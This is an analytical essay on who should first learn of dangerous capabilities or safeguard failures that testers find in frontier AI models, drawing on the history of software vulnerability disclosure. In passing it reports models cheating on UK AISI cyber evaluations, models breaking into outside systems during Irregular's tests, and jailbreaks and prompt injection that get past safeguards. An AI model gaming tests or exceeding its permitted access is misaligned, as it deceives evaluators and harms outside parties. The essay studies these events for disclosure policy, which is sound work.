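# Who should learn first when testers find dangerous capabilities in frontier AI models

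## What do testers find, and whom can they tell?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop them, government institutes, hired specialists and independent researchers test them before and after release. They check, among other things, whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a weapon, and whether its safeguards work. A tester who finds something worrying has to decide whether to tell the developer, a government or the public first. Each choice carries some mix of three risks: the people who could fix the problem may hear late or do nothing, the information may leak to someone who would misuse it, and officials or the public may mistake a modest result for an emergency.

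In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, had to decide whom to tell about a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. It worked on a model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), and the model's answers included step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, does not accept problems with the model itself and refers people to an email address for safety matters. He wrote there with redacted screenshots and received only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). He could have posted the technique on social media, where xAI would probably have noticed it, but so would people who wanted the same answers. He could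 also have gone to a government, but he would have needed to know which office to contact.

### How the tests work

A capability test sets the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and measures how far it gets. To find out the most a model can do, testers first remove obstacles. For example, staff at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, give models access to the open internet and disable some safety filters, according to *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, its report on a July 2026 incident. That same month, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score does not always reflect the skill the designers meant to measure.

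Before release, outside testers work with the developer's permission on a version the public cannot use, and the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the protections. After release, anyone with an account can probe the public version, and whatever they find is already available to other customers.

Safeguards keep customers from using some of a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of misuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block it when it looks harmful. The company deliberately tunes them to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that if they err slightly, the request they let through is harmless. Anthropic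 gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, under the name Claude Mythos 5. People testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could therefore reach very different findings about the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

### Three kinds of finding

The most basic finding is that a model has a dangerous capability, one that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists examples related to biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act on its own. The developer has the most direct means of reducing the danger. It can withhold the model, offer it only to vetted customers, add safeguards,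 or guard the weights more closely, since a thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers. Outside defenders can also help if someone tells them. Firms that synthesise DNA can tighten order screening, and power grid operators can harden their networks before a comparable model reaches an attacker.

Testers may instead find that the safeguards fail. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the testing non-profit FAR.AI reports that its staff got past all the real-time safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, and that OpenAI mitigated the problem in time for the launch. The developer has nearly all the power to repair such a failure, since it can retrain classifiers, close accounts or take the model offline. Users can sometimes protect themselves. For example, hidden instructions in a web page can make an AI assistant act against its user, and people who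 know this can limit what the assistant can access. A recipient learns little from hearing only that a jailbreak exists. Computer Weekly reported that UK government testers found some way past every system they examined, although the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

Researchers can also use a model to find weaknesses in other people's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so vendors cannot fix them with a patch. Everyone who relies on the affected cryptography has to move to newer standards, and the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They can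 restrict their models and keep their methods secret, but this would not fix anyone else's encryption.

Ordinary software flaws usually have an owner who can patch them, but the number of flaws being found is now itself a problem. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful model for defensive security work. According to company figures cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), these partners identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them not yet disclosed at the time.

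One test can produce more than one kind of finding. The cryptography work exposed weaknesses and also showed what the unreleased models could do. People who run encrypted systems need to hear about the weaknesses. The models' ability matters more to the people who guard the weights, and to governments trying to estimate how soon another laboratory will have a model with the same ability. Neither finding is an incident, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy; ideally, a finding comes before any such event.

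### How a capability differs from a software bug

Proposals for handling these findings mostly borrow from software security, where a researcher who finds a bug tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities differ enough from ordinary flaws to need their own rules. The differences look large for dangerous capabilities.

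There may be no patch for what testers find. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that programmers can often fix a software bug with a small change to the code, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to protect image classifiers from images altered to fool them, and have made little progress. A developer also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. And developers often want the model to have the capability, because the same skill that helps an attacker find a security flaw helps a defender find and fix it.

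Sinha and colleagues themselves give two exceptions to this contrast. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers live with both by blocking known attacks and adding more layers of defence. Safeguard failures can also be patched much like bugs. After Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more innocent coding requests. The software model therefore fits broken safeguards fairly well, but it is a bad fit for the capabilities those safeguards are meant to block.

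Rival models may also share the capability. UK AISI found that two recent models with openly available weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Persuading one developer to restrict one model therefore delays wider access to the capability, perhaps only briefly. A jailbreak can also work on several developers' models. Longpre and colleagues note that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to report the jailbreak to each developer.

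Software security has a common system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities, but there is no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks yet. Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft one with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. Comparison with existing tools can greatly change how severe a finding appears. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic then found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it was still the right comparison to make, and a tester with access to only one model cannot make it.

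Governments have not settled the matter either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that staff at AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have asked how to judge a bypass without knowing where a business has deployed the model. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided against publishing it. Outside testers therefore cannot check their results against its criteria.

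### Who the finders are and what binds them

A developer's in-house testers are often the first to learn of a dangerous capability, because they work with models long before release. They have employment contracts and duties of confidentiality, so management normally decides which findings to share outside the company.

Developers help set the terms on which contracted evaluators see unreleased models. FAR.AI withheld details of its GPT-5 work during what it called a responsible disclosure period. According to AI Frontiers, it also tests released models for governments, including for the EU's AI Office, so its staff may report to a company on one project and a regulator on the next. Working for several developers can also complicate disclosure. In late July 2026, the evaluation company Irregular told four developers that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. *One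 vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considered this a single issue, but the developers disclosed it to the public separately over about seven weeks, with Google last.

Government institutes depend heavily on developers' goodwill. UK AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) points out that its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no mandate to require companies to report AI incidents to it. An institute that published a finding without warning the developer might have more trouble getting access to the next model. However, when an institute makes the finding, part of a government already knows about it.

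Independent researchers are not contractually bound to secrecy unless they sign a non-disclosure agreement to join a bounty programme. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers, and that legal protections for good-faith security research may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Many researchers also do not know where to send a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reports that 36% of AI vendors have no disclosure channel. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accepted anonymous reports.

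Business partners and rivals also find problems, and Amazon is both to Anthropic. It told Anthropic promptly about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it on a call with White House officials about another subject and spoke to the treasury secretary the same day. Nobody seems to have planned that order of disclosure. Amazon also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which should make it harder to use a rival's weakness to win customers.

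### Order, detail and embargo

The three basic orders of disclosure are developer first, government first and public first. If the developer's own staff make the finding, the developer already knows, and the question is whom to tell second. If the weakness lies in an outside system, that system's maintainers are the ones who can repair it, and the AI developer may have little to contribute beyond the report.

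A finder can also tell several parties at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. This would settle the dispute over who learns first, but more people would know about each jailbreak from the first day. It also assumes that the recipients can handle the reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government recipient should have information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They would also send evidence of dangerous capabilities to other developers and outside experts, but would share commercially sensitive details of how a developer builds its models only with government.

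The finder chooses how much to tell as well as whom to tell. A report can state only that a problem exists, add how severe it is, or explain how to reproduce it. A developer repairing a safeguard needs full instructions for reproducing the problem, including the model version and whether the user reached the model through a website or another company's product. An official deciding whether to intervene needs to know the severity, with enough evidence to check it. The public can often do without the instructions. In the December cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Everyone else learned that the weaknesses existed, that they posed no immediate threat, and that the newer standards were unaffected. The companies withheld their methods and exact timelines. In late July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic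 weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in production. Even a bare announcement shows other capable laboratories that a search is worthwhile.

The remaining choice is the length of the embargo, the agreed period in which those who know keep quiet. Software embargoes have typically lasted a few months, which gives the vendor time to prepare a fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest that AI flaws without a patch may need longer, with more parties to coordinate. But a long embargo is riskier when rival developers catch up quickly. If open models stay four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks and a finder waits a year for defenders to prepare, anyone may already be able to download the capability by then.

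## What did software security learn from telling the vendor first?

Before security researchers settled on first telling the vendor, the company or project that maintains the flawed program, they tried two simpler rules. Private reports with no time limit often led to no fix, and immediate publication helped attackers exploit the flaws.

### From private reports to deadlines

In November 1988, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, crashed or slowed thousands of computers on the internet. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which received reports of security flaws and passed them to vendors. CERT/CC generally kept a flaw confidential until the vendor had a patch. This prevented attackers from learning about the flaw from CERT/CC, but it also let vendors delay repairs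 with few consequences. Researchers complained that their reports disappeared and that the eventual advisories contained too little detail for administrators to check anything.

Some of them began to publish instead. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993, and its subscribers posted full technical details of flaws, often with exploit code (a working program that attacks the flaw). Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers were already trading flaws in private. Administrators who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the vulnerable service, and vendors who had dismissed a problem as theoretical tended to reconsider once a demonstration was public. But malicious subscribers learned about the flaw on the same day as the people trying to fix it.

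A compromise took shape in 2000. A researcher using the name Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave the vendor five working days to answer a report. The researcher would delay publication while the vendor kept in touch and worked on the problem, but was free to publish if the vendor ignored the report. That October, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks or flaws that required changes to an established standard.

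Microsoft still thought researchers published too much. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, which blamed that year's worms, including Code Red and Nimda, on people who released exploit code. He was right that a worm's author can reuse published code. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind Code Red in June 2001, about a month before the worm infected more than 350,000 machines whose owners had not installed it. Keeping the flaw secret for longer before the patch would not have protected those owners, who needed more time or more urgency after it.

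The two camps gradually settled on reporting flaws privately first and publishing later, which is now called coordinated disclosure. Microsoft adopted the term in 2010 to replace "responsible disclosure", which had implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first issued in 2014, describes how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. It sets no universal deadline, so finders and vendors kept arguing about how long to wait before publishing.

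### Why a vendor left alone patches too late

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, the economists Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) worked out what the wait depends on. In their model, a planner such as CERT/CC sets a protected period during which a flaw stays secret, and the vendor, knowing the period, decides when to release its patch.

In outline, the vendor picks a patch date *t* to minimise *C(t)* + *λL(t, D)*. *C* is the cost of developing the patch, which falls when engineers have more time. *L* is users' expected losses from attacks, which grow with each day of delay and also depend on *D*, the day the planner publishes. The fraction *λ* is the share of those losses that the vendor bears through lost customers or a damaged reputation. A planner who cares about everyone would minimise *C(t)* + *L(t, D)*, counting users' losses in full. The vendor gets the whole saving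 from working slowly but bears only part of the harm, so it releases the patch later than is best for society.

Attackers can read about a flaw once it is published, so each day without a patch harms users more after the publication date *D* than before it. The vendor bears part of that added harm, so the planner can hurry the vendor by setting an earlier *D*. But if *D* comes before the vendor can reasonably finish a patch, users are exposed with nothing to install.

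A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose attackers who discover the flaw independently cost users an average of $1,000 a day while it is secret, and publication raises this to $16,000 a day until the patch is released. A patch that takes *t* days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by *t*. Everyone installs the patch as soon as it is released, and the vendor bears a quarter of users' losses.

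| Planner's policy | Patch released | Users' losses | Cost of patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 30 | $480,000 | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Publish on day 30 | Day 30 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Publish on day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Never publish before a patch | Day 120 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |

Instant publication gets the patch out 90 days sooner than indefinite secrecy, but it is by far the most expensive policy because users are exposed to a publicly known flaw for the whole month. Under indefinite secrecy, the vendor takes twice as long as it should. The 60-day deadline is the cheapest policy. The threat of publication is enough to make the vendor finish on the deadline, so the flaw is never public before it is patched. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that patch and publication sometimes coincide. The 30-day deadline is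 no better than secrecy in this example, because the rush adds $90,000 to the cost of the patch and prevents $90,000 of attacks.

Arora, Telang and Xu extend the model in two ways. First, they show that a longer embargo does not always lead to a better patch, although vendors often say it gives them time to produce one. Second, they consider users who can protect themselves with a workaround, such as disabling a feature, as soon as they hear about the flaw. Because publication helps these users, the planner shortens the embargo. Total harm can still go up, because users who cannot apply the workaround are exposed earlier.

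Researchers have tested whether publication speeds up vendors. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq. They estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of finishing on any given day, for example, an increase of that size would cut the average wait from 100 days to a little over 40.

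Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects patched faster than companies with closed code. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not published, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts inside vendors or handled the more important flaws. The main estimate has a similar weakness, because nobody assigned flaws to early publication at random. Still, the effect is large, it also appeared in a second dataset, and it fits what Project Zero later experienced.

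### Project Zero's 90 days

Google created Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for fixes. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes then took more than six months and some never came. The new team gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and then published the details.

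In January 2015 Project Zero held to its 90-day deadline and published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft complained publicly. The next month Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a fix, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). A 2020 trial, described in ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, kept details private for the full 90 days even if the vendor finished early, to give vendors less reason to rush out a poor fix and users more time to install the patch. In 2021 Project Zero replaced this with "90+30", which gave users an extra 30 days to patch before the technical details came out, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

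Project Zero rarely had to carry out its threat to publish unpatched flaws. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch. It also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are Google's own figures, and there is no comparison group. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that less prominent researchers had reported.

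Project Zero argues that publishing unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers. A typical report covers one flaw in a chain, and an attacker needs considerable skill to build the rest. Anyone with that skill could find other flaws without Project Zero's help. This argument was reasonable while skilled labour was scarce, but it is much less convincing when an AI model can supply the skill.

In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws before releasing their details. About a week after reporting a flaw to a vendor, it names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but it gives no technical information until then. Willis (2025) explained that fixes often stall between companies. For example, a graphics driver maker may have a patch ready that phone makers have not yet included in their updates. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Google Project Zero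 Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), liked the pressure on vendors but thought that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic.

The trial has also made Google's own delays visible. On 3 November 2026 Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five of them were in Android or Google's Pixel phones, and the oldest had gone unfixed for more than seven months.

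### Meltdown and Spectre

A 90-day deadline suits a flaw that one vendor can repair. Meltdown and Spectre were processor flaws that affected most of the world's computers, and no single company could protect those computers. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. The flaws let a program use traces of that guesswork to read data it should not have access to, including passwords. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Chips already in use could not be rebuilt, so protection also depended on operating system makers, browser makers and cloud providers, who all needed advance notice.

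The chip companies and Google brought in large firms such as Microsoft and Amazon under embargo, and eventually settled on 9 January 2018 for a joint announcement. But the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December, and several smaller cloud providers heard nothing. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, later complained that Intel had kept the companies that distribute Linux from talking to one another, so their engineers had to work on the same problem separately.

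Keeping the secret was also hard because Linux developers work in public. Late in 2017 they rushed through a major change that separated the kernel, the core of the operating system, from the memory of ordinary programs. On 26 December an AMD engineer posted a note saying that his company's chips did not need the change, and his explanation pointed to speculative execution, the guesswork described above. The Register published the outline of the flaw on 2 January. Outsiders were soon reproducing the attack, and Google and the others released the details on 3 January, six days earlier than planned. By then the embargo had lasted 216 days. Google had extended its usual Project Zero deadline, which it did only ten times in more than 2,100 cases. Other researchers had meanwhile found the flaws independently, and in total three teams discovered Meltdown and two discovered Spectre.

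The US government had no advance notice. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 January 2018 that Intel had warned a group of large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, while officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel replied that it had planned to brief the government before 9 January, but that the leak came first. Members of Congress feared that the Chinese authorities could have learned of the flaws from those customers and used them first, though no public evidence shows that they did.

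Intel had practical reasons for telling Lenovo and Alibaba before the US government. The companies had updates to prepare and machines to protect, and officials in Washington could not have repaired a processor. However, the government also runs many computers, and it had no chance to plan for them. (It might also have used the flaws for spying, which the next section discusses.) The omission most clearly harmed public advice. CERT/CC had no advance notice either, and in its first bulletin, on 3 January, it told people to replace their processors. It soon changed this advice to installing updates. Despite its decades of experience, CERT/CC had recommended something hugely expensive and mostly impossible, probably because it had only hours to assess flaws that others had studied for months.

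Some of Intel's patches were faulty even after seven months of preparation. On 22 January the company asked customers to stop installing them because they were making machines restart unexpectedly.

By default, Project Zero refuses to share its reports with affected third parties. It says embargoed sharing has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who is included. The Meltdown embargo had at least two of these problems, leaks and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. But telling only the chip companies would have been worse, since they could not have protected most users by themselves. Someone had to choose who else to tell, and Intel was poorly placed to do it because it had its own customers and reputation to consider.

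### How AI has shortened the wait

An embargo protects users only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the patch arrives. In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI had made Project Zero's old timetable "clearly insufficient". Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers can search just as quickly. The extra 30 days of secrecy after a patch no longer serve their purpose either. Attackers have long compared old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixes, and AI makes this so fast that she treats the delay between patch and attack as roughly zero. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the team's deadline will be 60 days starting in February 2027 and 30 days starting in January 2028.

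Three days later Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, also cut its deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the 90-day deadline with one of 30 days for the two most serious grades of flaw and 45 days for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the growing likelihood that someone else will find the same flaw. The new limits apply to reports made from January 2027. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already using is seven days, and Anthropic may add another seven if the maintainer is working on a fix. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic still intends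 to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

By contrast, OpenAI left its disclosure timelines open-ended by default in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), because it expected AI to uncover more complex bugs that maintainers would need longer to fix. In responding to the same technology, OpenAI gave more weight to the maintainers' workload, while Anthropic gave more weight to the risk that someone else would find the flaw first.

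Many open-source maintainers have gone further than either. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 message to a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) described a "deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find the same flaws and to give up on embargoes for them. His projects already capped secrecy at 90 days, but he said their procedures could hardly cope with so many private reports. Tarreau (2026), a long-standing Linux maintainer, replied that he had begun to treat such flaws as already public. He argued that embargoes now work against security because, while maintainers wait, users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, noted that maintainers of the internet's main address-lookup software seemed to be reaching the same conclusion.

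Linux then changed its rules for bugs found by AI. Under an older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, finders were to report privately and could delay a finished fix by seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation* (2026), Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. The documentation for Linux 7.1 adopts that approach because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Duplicate reports were another reason, since people reporting to a private list cannot see what others have sent. Tom's Hardware reports that maintainers were spending their time directing these people to fixes made weeks earlier.

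Another participant in the *Documentation* thread objected that a flaw anyone could find is not the same as a flaw everyone knows about, and that immediate disclosure draws attention to bugs only a few people had noticed. The objection is fair, and the maintainers' evidence does not fully answer it. They report many duplicates, but these come mostly from defenders, and nobody in the discussion measured how often attackers had found the same flaws. Attackers sometimes keep pace with defenders. The Decoder describes a Linux embargo in 2026 that collapsed within hours, after outsiders independently found and published the same kind of flaw. No Linux distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

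Arora, Telang and Xu's reasoning helps explain how these positions differ. In the invented example above, suppose rediscovery becomes so common that a secret flaw costs users $4,000 a day instead of $1,000. The best deadline then falls from 60 days to 30. If the figure reaches $16,000, the same as after publication, secrecy protects nobody and publication puts no extra pressure on the vendor. Project Zero and Anthropic are acting as though software is in the first situation, and Torvalds as though AI-found bugs in Linux are already in the second. In the second situation, a shorter deadline achieves little, and making repairs cheaper and faster is more useful. Stanley notes that some maintainers already use AI to write fixes.

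It is unclear how many vendors can meet a 30-day deadline. In early November, Project Zero's tracker listed 57 reports from 2026 as closed. Vendors had resolved 19 of them within 30 days. But they were working to a 90-day limit, and some would probably have gone faster under a shorter one.

### What vendor first depends on

The vendor has to be able to fix the flaw, and even those that can vary widely in speed. On the same tracker, the volunteers behind FreeType, a small library for displaying fonts, closed four reports in four days or fewer. Imagination, which designs graphics chips for other companies' devices, took between 84 and 101 days. Even capable maintainers can receive more reports than they can handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them, as Code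 Red's victims discovered.

The vendor also has to believe the deadline will be enforced. Project Zero made its deadline credible by publishing 60 unpatched flaws, granting very few exceptions, and listing Google's own overdue repairs alongside everyone else's. Anthropic has been more lenient so far. In an early review of its public ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that are already overdue, and will publish whatever remains unfixed from January 2027. This leniency is considerate towards overworked volunteers, but a vendor that has seen one deadline pass without publication may doubt the next.

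When several organisations must act, or the vendor does not answer, someone else has to coordinate. Anthropic's new policy is to bring in an outside coordinator if the vendor has not answered after 15 days. In June 2026 about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that gives critical open-source software a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A coordinator can stop one company from deciding alone which of its customers and competitors get a warning, but only if the finder or the vendor brings it in early. CERT/CC had the expertise and contacts to coordinate the response to Meltdown, but it learned of the flaw only when the public did, in January 2018.

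## What happened when the US government learned of software flaws first?

US officials learned about Meltdown from the news, but they know about some other flaws long before the vendor does. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for weaknesses in common software both to spy on foreign communications and to protect the government's most sensitive networks. When it finds one, it can tell the vendor, whose patch will then protect everyone, including the NSA's targets. If it keeps the flaw secret instead, it can use it to break into the targets' computers, but all other users stay vulnerable to any attacker who finds the same flaw. Since 2010 US agencies have had a formal procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a decision.

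### A secret policy and Heartbleed

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a classified directive on cybersecurity that called for a joint plan on offensive capabilities. Officials from several agencies then worked out what to do with zero-days, flaws that the vendor does not know about and so has not patched. Their policy took effect on 16 February 2010. Part of the pressure for it came from the NSA's own hackers, who considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, *After the Flood*, 2026). The policy stayed secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it in 2014 and obtained a redacted copy the next year.

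By then a bug called Heartbleed had forced the White House to discuss the subject in public. On 7 April 2014 researchers announced the flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of the world's web servers used. An attacker could send a server a malformed request and get back up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret keys. Four days later Bloomberg reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The agency denied this, and no public evidence has since confirmed the report. The intelligence director's office added that the White House had "reinvigorated" its process for deciding when to disclose flaws, which suggests that agencies had not been using it much.

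On 28 April the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, explained the policy in a blog post, *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014). He repeated that the government had not known about the bug. He wrote that a "huge stockpile" of undisclosed flaws would not be in the national interest if it left the public unprotected, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Heartbleed* reported, and he presented the process as "biased toward responsibly disclosing the vulnerability". But he also defended keeping some flaws secret, because disclosure can mean losing intelligence about terrorists or foreign hackers.

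Daniel listed the questions he wanted agencies to answer before they kept a flaw secret. They included how much harm a hostile state or criminal group could do with the flaw, how badly the government needed the intelligence it could gather by using it, whether the government could get that intelligence another way, and how likely someone else was to find the flaw. He also asked whether agencies could use a flaw briefly before disclosing it.

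In December 2013, a group of experts appointed by President Obama after Edward Snowden's leaks had recommended a stricter policy. It wanted the government to normally get zero-days fixed at once, and to use one only briefly, for high-priority intelligence, after senior officials had approved. Daniel made brief use a question to consider rather than a requirement. Goldsmith (2014), in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, called Daniel's statement admirable but took it to imply that actual policy fell short.

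### The 2017 charter, step by step

On 15 November 2017 Rob Joyce published a charter for the process. Joyce had Daniel's old job under President Trump and had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described the charter as a response to demands for transparency, which had grown since the Shadow Brokers group leaked NSA attack tools. Under the charter, agencies disclose a flaw unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

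The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, whether in commercial products, open-source software or industrial control systems. It binds contractors as well as government staff. An agency that learns of such a flaw sends a description to the NSA, which serves as the secretariat, names the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The NSA circulates the submissions, arranges the discussions and keeps the records, under a director on the National Security Council staff.

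| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw with a recommendation | Agency that learned of it | As soon as practicable |
| Notify the other agencies | NSA, as secretariat | One business day |
| Claim an interest, and agree or object | Other agencies | Five business days |
| Try to settle an objection | The agencies that disagree, with the secretariat | Seven business days |
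| Decide what remains in dispute | Equities Review Board | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
| Tell the vendor, if the decision is to disclose | Submitting agency | Seven business days where practical |
| Reconsider a flaw kept secret | Equities Review Board | Every year |

A flaw that everyone agrees to disclose can reach the vendor within about two weeks. A disputed one can take around two months, because the discussions take 13 business days, the board may not meet for another month, and notifying the vendor takes up to seven more business days. The government could therefore spend longer deciding whether to report a serious flaw than Anthropic's new 30-day deadline will give a vendor to fix one.

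The Equities Review Board has members from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office and seven departments: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. Defense includes the NSA and Cyber Command, and Justice includes the FBI. Members try to agree, and if they can't, they decide by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials through the National Security Council.

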